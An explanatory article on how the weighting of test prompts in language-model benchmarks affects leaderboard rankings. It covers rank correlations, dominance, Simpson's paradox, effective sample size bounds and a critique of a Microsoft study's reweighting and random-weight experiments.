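# How the weighting of test prompts changes language model rankings

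## What a benchmark average assumes about use

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and independent testers run many models on the same prompts, average each model's scores, and publish a leaderboard that ranks the models by their averages. People use the leaderboard to pick a model or to judge whether a new one improves on the last.

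A benchmark average usually counts every prompt equally. Equal weighting is a choice, though it seldom looks like one. If half the prompts are about mathematics, mathematics makes up half the score, even for leaderboard readers who will never ask the model a mathematical question. Weighting the same prompts differently can change the models' ranking even if their answers stay the same.

### From prompts to a ranked list

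*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, a Microsoft paper by Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), breaks the standard procedure for comparing models on a benchmark into four steps. The evaluator collects a response from each model to each prompt, scores every response, averages each model's scores, and compares the averages. Scoring produces a table with one column per model and one row per item, meaning a single test prompt or task. On many benchmarks the entries are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To rank the models, the evaluator has to reduce each column to a single number, which requires deciding how much each row counts.

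Write qᵢ for a model's score on item i, and wᵢ for the item's weight, which is the share of the total score given to it. Weights are never negative and they sum to 1. The model's overall score is then

S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

Equal weighting sets every weight to 1/n, and the sum becomes the ordinary average of the n scores.

A slice is a group of items that share a feature such as topic, language or difficulty, and its weight is the sum of its items' weights. When all items are weighted equally, a slice's weight is its share of the items, so it can be large without anyone having chosen it. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Of its 2,294 items, the research group Epoch AI counts 850 from one project, the web framework Django, which gives Django a weight of 37%. In SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 items, Django's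 share is nearly half, and five projects account for over 80% (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

Dropping an item from a benchmark also changes the weighting, by giving that item a weight of zero. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "flawed", Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 items because they do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 items, and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Scores published under the same benchmark name are therefore averages with slightly different weights. The effect is small here. Epoch AI calculates that its exclusions would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8% and could not change any model's score by more than 3.2 points. The same arithmetic applies when someone averages several benchmarks into a combined index.

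Reweighting prompts, which changes only the w's, is easy to confuse with rewording them, which can change the scores (the q's) because the model may answer the new version differently. Rewording can also reorder models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that a single change that preserved the meaning, such as a typo or an added line break, altered the order of six models in 63% of cases. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other, so an evaluator could average over twenty phrasings of every question and still have a benchmark that is half mathematics.

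### When every prompt should count the same

The target distribution is the mix of prompts a model would receive in the use it is being evaluated for. For a travel company's help desk, that might be mostly requests for refunds and booking changes, in several languages, with almost no algebra.

Suppose the company draws n prompts at random from this traffic and uses them as its benchmark. Each kind of prompt will then appear about as often in the benchmark as in the traffic. If 30% of the traffic is about refunds, about 30% of the items will be too, and refunds will carry about 30% of the weight in a plain average. Equal weighting therefore suits this benchmark, and extra weights on the common kinds would count their frequency twice. In statistical terms, the plain average is an unbiased estimate of the model's mean score over the target distribution.

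Prompts can have different chances of being drawn. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends probability samples, in which the evaluator knows every unit's chance of selection and no chance is zero. If the travel company draws rare complaints at ten times their natural rate, it can recover the original mix by giving each complaint a tenth of the weight of an ordinary prompt. This correction requires known selection chances. One experiment in the paper imitated unknown chances with samples that included responses users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses. Averaging these samples as if they were random gave a bias similar to that of a typical online opt-in survey panel. An evaluator could not have detected the skew from the labelled scores alone.

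Even a random sample represents only the population it came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a statistical model for interpreting benchmark results. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a benchmark's fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A plain average can estimate either, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because the fixed questions are then only a sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider universe.

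This distinction is useful, but the travel company needs neither quantity. A universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark still has the benchmark's mix. Adding ten thousand more items of the same kind would make the average more precise but no more representative of the help desk's traffic.

### Where the items come from

Few benchmarks are random samples. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 17.1% used some random sampling and 7.0% used only random sampling. Even when makers sampled randomly, they drew from a task space they had defined themselves, which might be a database of scientific papers rather than a log of what people ask. Most benchmarks combine several sources. Their makers wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of cases, reused earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, and took items from human exams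 and other existing material in 38.2%. They relied entirely on data that was easy to get for 12.3% of benchmarks, and partly on such data for another 27.0%.

The source of a benchmark's questions affects what its average measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A benchmark built from AIME questions therefore gives almost no weight to arithmetic with large, awkward numbers, and a high score on it doesn't indicate how well a model would handle them.

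CommonsenseQA, one of the benchmarks that Ailem and colleagues study, consists of 12,102 multiple-choice questions written by crowd workers. Another, ANLI, tests whether a statement follows from a short text, using examples that people wrote over repeated rounds to defeat a model. Each topic's share of these benchmarks depends on what occurred to the writers and, in ANLI's case, on what the model got wrong, and neither has much to do with how often the topic comes up in use.

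Humanity's Last Exam takes the filtering of hard cases much further. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes how they built it. Experts had to test each question on leading models and could submit only those the models failed to answer. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that stumped the models of the time, and expert review cut these to a public set of 2,500. Mathematics makes up 41% of the set, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%. So the average reflects a particular mix of subjects and gives almost no weight to anything models could already do when the experts wrote the questions.

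The benchmark's makers wanted to find the limits of what models can do, and they emphasised mathematics on purpose, as a test of reasoning that carries over to other fields. A random sample of everyday questions would be poor for finding those limits, since strong models would get nearly all of them right. These are good reasons for the design as a test of ability, but they don't make the resulting ranking a good guide for someone choosing a model to answer everyday questions.

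Benchmarks built from real tasks also have this problem. Every item in SWE-bench Verified began as an issue in a real software project. The makers kept only issues with a fix that the project had accepted and that changed its tests, and human annotators then removed issues with unclear descriptions. According to Brand and Denain, this selection favours small, isolated bugs: 87% of the items are bug fixes and 9% are feature requests, and about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

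A few researchers have compared the mix of tasks in benchmarks with the mix outside them. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched items from 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks, for instance in a web browser) to US occupations. The items cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the items and legal work for 0.3%, although most tasks in both fields are digital. I would not treat employment shares as the right weights, though.

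People who write software may well use agents far more than managers do, and Wang and colleagues note that programming skill can speed up work in many other fields. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) gets closer to actual use because it includes questions that people have asked language models. Those questions cover many topics, while the benchmark items concentrate on one and barely cover others, including the energy transition.

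Real use also has no single mix of prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that the prompts people write shift significantly over time, between groups of users and across regions. Ailem and colleagues conclude that there is generally "no universally correct distribution of interest", because the right distribution depends on the application. A better benchmark can suit more uses, but no single average can match them all.

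### Seven mathematics prompts out of twelve

Ailem and colleagues open with a toy benchmark of twelve prompts, seven on mathematics and five on code or text generation. When every prompt has equal weight, the model that excels at mathematics ranks first. When they adjust the weights to account for overlapping prompts, the ranking changes. In their experiments on real benchmarks, some models moved by as many as five places.

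Suppose four models take a test with seven mathematics items and five others, and a user expects only a quarter of their own prompts to be mathematics. Each mathematics item then gets a weight of 0.25/7, or about 0.036, and each of the others gets 0.75/5, or 0.15. Under equal weighting, every item would get 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Model | Mathematics (of 7) | Other (of 5) | Equal weighting | Mathematics at one quarter |
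|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 67% | 40% |
| B | 3 | 4 | 58% | 71% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 50% | 56% |
| D | 2 | 2 | 33% | 37% |

Model A drops from first place to third, even though all the answers are the same. Neither ranking is the true one. A company that tutors students in mathematics should prefer A, and might want to give mathematics a weight even higher than seven twelfths.

### How closely two rankings agree

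Equal weighting gives the order A, B, C, D, and the user's order is B, C, A, D. Researchers measure how similar two rankings are with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is exactly reversed. There are two common versions.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking the order of each pair of models. The four models in the example form six pairs. A and B changed order, as did A and C, and the other four pairs kept theirs. Tau is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

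Spearman's rho depends on the number of places, d, that each model moves. For k models without ties, rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(k(k² − 1)), where Σd² is the sum of the squared moves. Here A moves two places, B and C move one each, and D does not move, so the sum is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and rho is 1 − 36/60, or 0.40. Because the moves are squared, one long move lowers rho more than several short ones of the same total length.

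| New order | Pairs that change order | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| B, C, A, D | 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| B, C, D, A | 3 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| D, C, B, A | 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Romanou and colleagues added quotation marks or line breaks around prompts that contained no worked examples, and report average rank correlations (rho) of 0.63 to 0.67 for their six models. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth would give a rho of 0.83, so the formatting changes reordered the models more than that on average.

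Both measures can mislead someone who only wants the best model. The top two rows of the table have identical values, but the winner changes only in the first. On a leaderboard of 20 models, swapping the top two leaves tau at 0.99. Neither measure accounts for the size of score differences either, so a swap between models a tenth of a point apart counts as much as one between models twenty points apart.

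## When a change of weights reverses two models

A small change of weights can reverse two models separated by a tenth of a point, but usually not two separated by twenty points. The effect also depends on which parts of the benchmark each model does well on, so the same change can reverse one pair of models and not another pair with the same gap.

### The gap as a weighted sum

The gap between two models is one model's score minus the other's. If Model A scores aₛ on slice s and Model B scores bₛ, the gap on that slice is gₛ = aₛ − bₛ. Both overall scores use the same weights, so the overall gap is the weighted sum of the slice gaps:

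G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ

Replacing the weights w with new weights w′ changes the gap by Σ(w′ₛ − wₛ)gₛ. If A leads, so that G is positive, B overtakes A exactly when

Σ(w′ₛ − wₛ)gₛ < −G

The left side must be negative, so weight must have moved, on balance, towards slices that are worse for A, and its size must exceed A's lead. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) gives the same condition for any change to how a benchmark is run: the shift must oppose the original order and exceed the original margin.

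Take a benchmark with 1,000 items in three slices.

| Slice | Items | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 500 | 80% | 70% | +10 |
| Coding | 300 | 60% | 65% | −5 |
| Writing | 200 | 50% | 65% | −15 |
| All items, equal weighting | 1,000 | 68.0% | 67.5% | +0.5 |

A user who mostly needs help with writing might weight the slices at 20%, 20% and 60%. Model B then leads by 66 to 58.

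A much smaller change erases A's lead. A leads by 10 points in mathematics and trails by 15 in writing, so each percentage point of weight moved from mathematics to writing lowers its overall lead by 0.25 points. Moving two percentage points, the same as replacing 20 of the 500 mathematics items with writing items, produces a tie at 67.4%. A tie takes 3.3 percentage points if the weight moves from mathematics to coding, and 5 if it moves from coding to writing. Giving each slice a third of the weight, which sounds as neutral as weighting every item equally, puts B ahead by 66.7% to 63.3%.

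When a benchmark has only two slices, two models can change order at only one threshold weight. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) compares language models as judges on a benchmark in eight languages. Of 15 pairs of models, 7 changed order between languages, and all 7 reversals remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. GPT-4o led GPT-5.4 by 35.6 points in English but trailed it by 11.3 in Spanish. On a mix of these two languages, GPT-4o would stay ahead until Spanish made up about 76% of the weight.

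With more slices, the threshold becomes a line or a surface. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, study rankings built from weighted scores, such as university league tables. The weights at which two entries tie form a flat surface that divides the space of possible weights in two. In the three-slice example, Model A leads whenever five times the mathematics weight plus twice the coding weight exceeds 3, with weights written as fractions. Weighting all items equally gives 3.1, just enough for A to lead.

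Chen and Jagadish also show that the weights producing any one ranking form a convex region. So if A beats B under two weightings, it also beats B under every blend of the two. This helps someone who knows only roughly what a model will be used for. If A beats B at the most extreme mixes they consider possible, it also beats B at every mix in between.

### Leads that no slice weights can reverse

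If Model A scores at least as well as Model B on every slice, no choice of slice weights can put B ahead, because a weighted sum of gaps that are all zero or positive can't be negative. This condition is called dominance. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that dominance is also necessary to rule out every reversal, because if the leader trails on even one slice, putting all the weight on that slice reverses the order.

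Chen and Jagadish give an example with three job candidates. The first scores 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, the second 99 and 89, and the third 84 and 94. The second candidate overtakes the first once aptitude has more than three quarters of the weight. The third cannot come first under any weighting, because the first candidate scores higher on both.

Foster and his co-authors use the Human Development Index, a United Nations index that averages scores for health, education and income. In the 2004 data, Australia led Sweden by about 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components, so no weighting could put Sweden first. Canada led Ireland by 0.037 on health, and moving 5 percentage points of weight from each of the other two components to health put Canada ahead overall.

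They measure this difference with a number between 0 and 1:

r* = G / (G + M)

Here M is the largest slice gap in favour of the trailing side, or zero if there is none. Suppose an evaluator keeps most of the original weighting but lets someone else reallocate a share r of the total weight in any way they like. The order is safe as long as r is no larger than r*. For Australia and Sweden r* is 1, and for Ireland and Canada it is 0.14. For the two models above it is 0.5/15.5, or about 0.03. (That is slightly more than the two percentage points needed for a tie because the reallocated weight comes from all three slices in proportion, and not just from mathematics.)

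Dominance is more common when the models' rankings are similar across slices. Foster and colleagues show that, with two slices and no ties, the share of pairs with dominance is (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau between the two slice rankings. This is because one model dominates another when it ranks higher on both slices. A tau of 0.8 would make 90% of pairs safe from reversal. With more slices, applying the formula to the lowest tau between any two of them gives an upper limit on the share.

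For the Human Development Index, the lowest tau was 0.55, so at most 78% of country pairs could be safe from reversal. Of the 15,576 pairs, 69.8% were safe. For the Index of Economic Freedom, only 6.5% were safe, because some of its ten components rank countries in nearly unrelated or opposing ways.

Reversals are therefore rare when slice scores are strongly correlated, and an elaborate debate about weights is then probably a waste of time. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) recommends the simplest transparent average when indicators mostly rise together and rankings are stable. The weights hardly matter in *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking tasks. Tripling the weight of one category of grading criteria at a time kept Kendall's tau with the original ranking at 0.944 or higher and moved no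 model more than one place.

The top of a ranking is usually less secure than these overall figures suggest, because the leaders are close together. Among the ten countries with the highest Human Development Index, one country dominated the other in only 4 of 45 pairs. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between two benchmarks in a combined index, yet dropping one of them moved the leading model to fourth place.

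Dominance also depends on how finely someone divides the benchmark. Foster and colleagues analysed the same data for an environmental index at three levels of detail. They found that 47.4% of pairs were safe with two components, 4.2% with six and 1.5% with ten. The share fell because the finer components ranked some pairs in opposite orders, and the coarser components had averaged these differences away. Similarly, a model that leads on mathematics overall may trail on geometry. Adding components doesn't by itself reduce the share, since copying a component and splitting its weight between the copies changes nothing.

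All of this assumes that the overall score is a weighted average of slice scores, but some popular measures, such as AUROC, aren't. Researchers use AUROC to judge whether a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. When the answers come from several tasks, many of the comparisons are between a right answer from one task and a wrong answer from another, so the pooled AUROC can't be calculated from the tasks' separate AUROCs.

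Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a method with a perfect AUROC of 1 in each of three groups that scores only 0.67 on an even mix of them. A rival method scores 0.71 on every mix, so it loses within each group but wins on the even mix. They also found reversals in real data when they compared 35 methods of estimating uncertainty on 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B to four tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method won on all four tasks but still lost under some mix of them. If an evaluator instead computes AUROC within each task and averages the results, a method that wins on every task also wins overall, but the average doesn't test whether confidence scores are comparable across tasks.

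### Reweighting individual items

The finest division treats each item as its own slice. The leader then dominates only if the trailing model never gets an item right that the leader gets wrong, which rarely happens between models of similar ability. Some set of item weights will therefore reverse almost any close pair. It is more useful to know how far the weights must move from equality to do so.

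A standard measure of that distance uses the effective sample size:

n_eff = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) notes that the effective sample size, n_eff, lies between 1 and n. It equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single item has all the weight. Dropping half the items and weighting the rest equally gives n/2. The name comes from statistical precision. According to *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting survey samples, the survey statistician Kish's formula estimates how much "haphazard" weights inflate the variance of an average. The inflation factor is n/n_eff, assuming the weights are unrelated to the scores. Weighting for a chosen use does reduce precision, but here n/n_eff is used only to measure how unequal the weights are.

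Now let dᵢ be the gap on item i, which is 1 if only Model A is right, −1 if only Model B is right, and 0 if they do equally well. Let d̄ be the plain average of these gaps and s their standard deviation. The new weights change the overall gap by

Σwᵢdᵢ − d̄ = Σ(wᵢ − 1/n)(dᵢ − d̄)

Subtracting d̄ inside the sum is harmless because the changes in weight add up to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. The squared changes in weight sum to 1/n_eff − 1/n, and the squared deviations of the gaps sum to ns². Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

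|change in the gap| ≤ s × √(n/n_eff − 1)

This is a special case of an older limit on how much any average can differ between two probability distributions (Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang, 2016, *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification*). For a benchmark, the two distributions are the equal weights and the new weights.

Suppose model A alone is right on 10% of the items, model B alone is right on 8%, and on the rest both are right or both are wrong. A then leads by 2 points, and the standard deviation of the item gaps is √(0.18 − 0.02²), or about 0.42. For a tie, √(n/n_eff − 1) must be at least 0.02/0.42, or about 0.047, so n/n_eff must be at least 1.002. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, this means the effective sample size must fall to about 998 or lower.

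In this weighting, each item that only A gets right loses about 11% of its weight, each item that only B gets right gains about 11%, and the others barely change. The A-only items and the B-only items then each make up 8.9% of the total weight. Anyone who saw the weights without the models' answers would see something very close to equal weighting.

### Direction and size

Nobody chooses weights like these by accident, because they require knowing which model gets which item right. The bound gives the worst case. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a weighted average in a survey. When every item is in the sample, it becomes

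change in the gap = ρ × s × √(n/n_eff − 1)

where ρ is the correlation, across items, between the weights and the gaps. The square root measures the size of the reweighting and ρ its direction. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is what remains when ρ is 1 or −1. For the pair of models with a 2-point gap, the formula gives the correlation needed for a tie at each size of reweighting.

| n/n_eff | Effective sample size, of 1,000 items | Correlation needed for a tie |
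|---|---|---|
| 1.002 | 998 | −1.00 |
| 1.01 | 990 | −0.47 |
| 1.1 | 909 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 500 | −0.05 |

A large reweighting can put B ahead of A even if it only slightly favours items that suit B. Random weights on 1,000 items typically have a correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative, with the gaps between the two models' scores on each item. At an effective sample size of 500, random weights would usually leave A in the lead, though not always.

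The three-slice benchmark shows the same thing without singling out individual items. Moving two percentage points from mathematics to writing raises n/n_eff to only 1.003 but erases A's lead. Moving 25 percentage points out of coding, with 10 going to mathematics and 15 to writing, makes the weights 60% for mathematics, 5% for coding and 35% for writing. This raises n/n_eff to 1.34, a far larger departure from equal weighting, yet A still leads by half a point, with 68.5% to B's 68.0%. Moving any amount of weight from writing to mathematics only increases A's lead.

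So the direction of a reweighting matters more than its size. If two models have close scores, reporting only that the new weights are "close to equal" gives readers very little reassurance about their ranking. Reporting which slices gained weight and which model does better on them is more informative.

Reweightings in practice usually follow some feature of the prompts, which limits how precisely they can favour one model. For weights that follow difficulty, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a different bound in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and assume that the gap between two models changes by no more than L per unit of difficulty. If turning the benchmark's mix into the target mix requires moving weight an average distance W along the scale, the overall gap changes by at most L × W. For example,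 if the gap shifts steadily by 30 points from the easiest items to the hardest, moving the weight by an average of a tenth of the scale changes the overall gap by at most 3 points, so a model that leads by more than 3 points on the target mix also leads on the benchmark. The bound is much weaker if one model fails abruptly above some level of difficulty, because L would then be very large.

### Comparing models scored on different mixes

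A model that does better on every slice is certain to rank higher only if both models' scores use the same weights. Suppose Model C scores 75% on mathematics, 55% on coding and 45% on writing, each 5 points below Model A. On the original benchmark, C scores 63%. If A's score comes from the writing-heavy mix, it is 58%, and C appears to be 5 points better.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison holds within every group but reverses in the combined data. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Blyth named it after Edward H. Simpson in a 1972 paper. In a typical example, from a test question in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), Department A of a university admits a smaller share of its applicants than Department B, but a larger share of humanities applicants and a larger share of science and engineering applicants. The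 two departments receive different mixes of applications, so the overall rates can't show which one is stricter.

The false result separates into two parts. If A's mix has weights wₛ and C's has weights vₛ, the difference between their published scores is

Σwₛ(aₛ − cₛ) + Σ(wₛ − vₛ)cₛ

The first sum, +5 points here, is the gap on a common mix. The second, −10 points, is the change in C's score when it moves from its own mix to A's, which does not depend on A's ability. They add up to the misleading −5.

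Published scores on a fixed benchmark mostly avoid this problem because all the models answer the same items. It is more likely to appear in records of actual use. A company that sends its hardest requests to its strongest model, and then compares success rates across models, may find that the strongest one looks worst. The company can correct for this by computing each model's success rate on each slice and applying the same weights to every model. If no model does best on every slice, the company still has to use its judgment to choose the weights.

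Some authors use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tests whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The combined results showed no such effect, but a breakdown by context showed significant harm in ambiguous situations for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability, which the paper links to Simpson's paradox. An average can hide harm even when both versions of a model answer the same questions, because gains on one group of questions offset losses on another.

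An analysis that allows for uncertain weights can also mistakenly compare systems on different mixes of prompts. Martinez (2026), in *Measuring GEO Visibility*, gives a fictional example with two kinds of prompt. System A succeeds on 30% of the first kind and 90% of the second, and System B on 50% and 60%. If the first kind's weight can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, A's score ranges from 42% to 78% and B's from 52% to 58%. With the same weight for both systems, A trails by at most 10 points and leads by at most 20. Subtracting the ends of the two ranges instead gives a deficit of up to 16 points and a lead of up to 26. The 16-point deficit compares A's score at a weight of 80% with B's at a weight of 20%, and both weights can't apply to the same use of the systems.

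## Reweighting individual prompts within one benchmark

Some set of prompt weights will reverse the order of almost any two models with close scores, but that doesn't show how often plausible weights reorder real models. Ailem and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens on four benchmarks, using models from 2023 and earlier. Their paper appeared at a conference in August 2024 with Charlotte Siska as first author, so some readers will know it as Siska et al.

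| Benchmark | Task | Test items | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Judge whether a statement follows from a text | 1,200 | 12 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation of a described event | 1,005 | 13 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 1,221 | 14 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarise a news story | 1,150 | 8 |

The models included Claude 2, Falcon-180B, several sizes of Llama, and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers marked answers on the first three benchmarks as right or wrong and scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches that of a reference summary.

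The study looks for structure in the items and builds weights from it, and separately draws weights at random. These two parts are easy to confuse but need separate interpretations. The random weighting is an old statistical method under another name.

### Do models succeed on the same items?

Ailem and colleagues tested whether the rows of the score table, which has one row per item and one column per model, are more similar to each other than they would be by chance. They shuffled each column separately, which keeps each model's total score the same but assigns its right answers to random items. Then they computed the similarity of every pair of rows in the real and shuffled tables, and compared the averages and the 75th and 95th percentiles of these similarities.

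They measured the similarity between two prompts in three ways. Hamming similarity is the share of models with the same result on both prompts. Cosine and Jaccard similarity depend on how much the set of models that succeeded on one prompt overlaps with the set that succeeded on the other.

On ANLI and CommonsenseQA, the 95th percentile was higher in the real table than in nearly all the shuffled ones for every measure (p = 0.0009). On HellaSwag, this held for the 75th percentile but not the 95th. A test comparing whole distributions showed a clear difference on all three benchmarks. The summaries, tested only with cosine similarity, also had significantly more similar rows than expected by chance.

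The p-values for average Hamming similarity in these results, between 0.52 and 0.60, are uninformative. The average depends only on how many right answers each column contains, so shuffling a column can't change it.

The other results are convincing, but they don't show that a benchmark contains redundant items, and by themselves they give no reason to abandon equal weighting. The shuffled tables assume that each model's successes are unrelated to any other model's. That assumption is false whenever some items are harder than others, because most models will get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. A help desk that drew its test items at random from its own traffic would therefore get the same result, provided some requests were harder than others.

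To find a more specific explanation, Ailem and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and used regression to test whether prompts with similar meanings had similar rows. They found this pattern in the news summaries, where stories about the economy, for example, tended to have similar rows. They didn't find it in ANLI, and the evidence for HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA was weak. They suspect that in the multiple-choice benchmarks the embeddings mostly reflected similarities among the answer options.

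ANLI also includes notes in which people explained why a model got an item wrong. Items with similar notes did tend to have similar rows. People attributed several of the errors to arithmetic, such as a failure to add up the games a tennis player lost over two sets. Ailem and colleagues conclude that shared points of failure probably matter more than shared subject matter. This is plausible, but the notes were written when the dataset was made, around 2020, so they describe the mistakes of older models than those in the study.

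If this is right, sorting prompts by topic can miss how two models differ. A tennis question and an ice hockey question may both require subtraction, while two tennis questions may have nothing in common except the sport.

### Weights built from clusters of items

Ailem and colleagues then grouped items with similar rows into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that gave the highest silhouette score. This score measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, and its maximum is 1. It was 0.52 to 0.61 for the three right-or-wrong benchmarks, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 after shuffling. For CNN/Daily Mail it was 0.25 before shuffling and 0.21 after, so its clusters were barely better than those in random data.

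They then scored the models in three new ways. The simplest keeps one representative item from each cluster and drops the rest. The other two keep every item but weight it by its distance d from the representative. For item i in a cluster C, the distance-based weight is

wᵢ = (dᵢ / sum of d over C) × (items in C / items in the benchmark)

The inverse-distance weight replaces each d with 1/d. Distance weights favour unusual items, and inverse-distance weights favour typical ones.

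Suppose a cluster holds four of a benchmark's ten items, the representative and three others at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 from it. The distance weights are 0 for the representative and 10%, 10% and 20% for the others. They add up to 40%, the same share the cluster has under equal weighting. Neither formula moves weight between clusters, so a cluster that is too big for some purpose still gets too much weight. The inverse formula also divides by zero for the representative, so anyone who uses it has to set a minimum distance.

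These three schemes produced the changes of up to five places, which are large when at most 14 models are being ranked. It is less clear what the new rankings measure.

With just two models, A and B, items can follow four patterns: both models right, only A right, only B right, and both wrong. If each pattern forms a cluster, the representatives-only scheme reduces the benchmark to four items, and both models score 50%. This happens even if A gets 80% of the original items right and B gets 60%, because the scheme counts a rare pattern as much as a common one.

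Real clusters are coarser than this, but they also have the weakness of sorting items by the outcome that the benchmark is supposed to measure. A cluster might consist of the items that only the GPT-4 models got right, including some arithmetic, some trick wording and a few items whose answer key is wrong. That category doesn't match any kind of traffic a company would recognize, and a company could estimate its share of traffic only by running all the models on its prompts and grading the answers.

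The weights also depend on which models are in the comparison. Adding a thirteenth model to the ANLI table adds a result to every prompt's row, which can change the clusters and therefore the scores of the original twelve. Because the weights are derived from the models' successes, they can also correlate much more strongly with the differences between two models' results than weights chosen for unrelated reasons. The five-place moves are therefore good evidence that rankings can be fragile, but they don't reliably indicate how much the rankings would change if the models were used for something else.

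In another experiment, Ailem and colleagues rebuilt each benchmark one prompt at a time, adding either a random prompt or the one least similar to those already included. With random additions, scores stayed close to their final values on every benchmark. When they added the least similar ANLI prompts first, every model's score stayed around 50% for the first 400. At 400 prompts, both versions include a third of the benchmark, so the number of prompts left out can't explain the difference.

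### A hundred thousand random weightings

Ailem and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on any particular weighting scheme. They drew 100,000 sets of item weights, with every possible set equally likely, and rescored the models under each. A model's score could change by up to 10% on ANLI, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, and by up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the draws. On CNN/Daily Mail, swaps between any two models occurred less than 0.01% of the time.

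The paper describes this as characterising performance over the distribution of all possible weights. The statistics literature suggests that the test may be less demanding than that description implies, so a ranking that passes it may not be safe for every use.

The ordinary bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates how much an average would vary from sample to sample by drawing new samples from the existing one. Each new sample consists of n observations drawn with replacement from the original n. An observation's weight in the new sample is the number of times it was drawn divided by n, so the possible weights are 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. In *The Bayesian Bootstrap*, Rubin (1981) proposed a version that produces a probability distribution for the unknown average itself.

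Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that Rubin's weights can be drawn by generating an exponential random number for each observation and dividing each by their total. This makes all sets of weights equally likely. Ailem and colleagues used a different algorithm to sample from the same distribution. Their 100,000 weightings are therefore draws of the Bayesian bootstrap, and the spread of the results estimates sampling error, the uncertainty from having only about 1,200 items.

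The ordinary bootstrap and Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap give nearly identical answers for an average. According to Clyde and Lee's *Bagging and the Bayesian Bootstrap*, the weights in the ordinary version have (n + 1)/n times the variance of those in the Bayesian version. With n = 1,200 items, the difference is less than 0.1%.

### The spread that random weights produce

Rubin's weights come from a special case of the Dirichlet distribution, the standard way to draw random weights that sum to 1. The symmetric form of the distribution has one parameter, the concentration α. Rubin's weights use α = 1, which makes every set of weights equally likely. Larger values keep the weights closer to equal, while smaller values concentrate them on fewer units.

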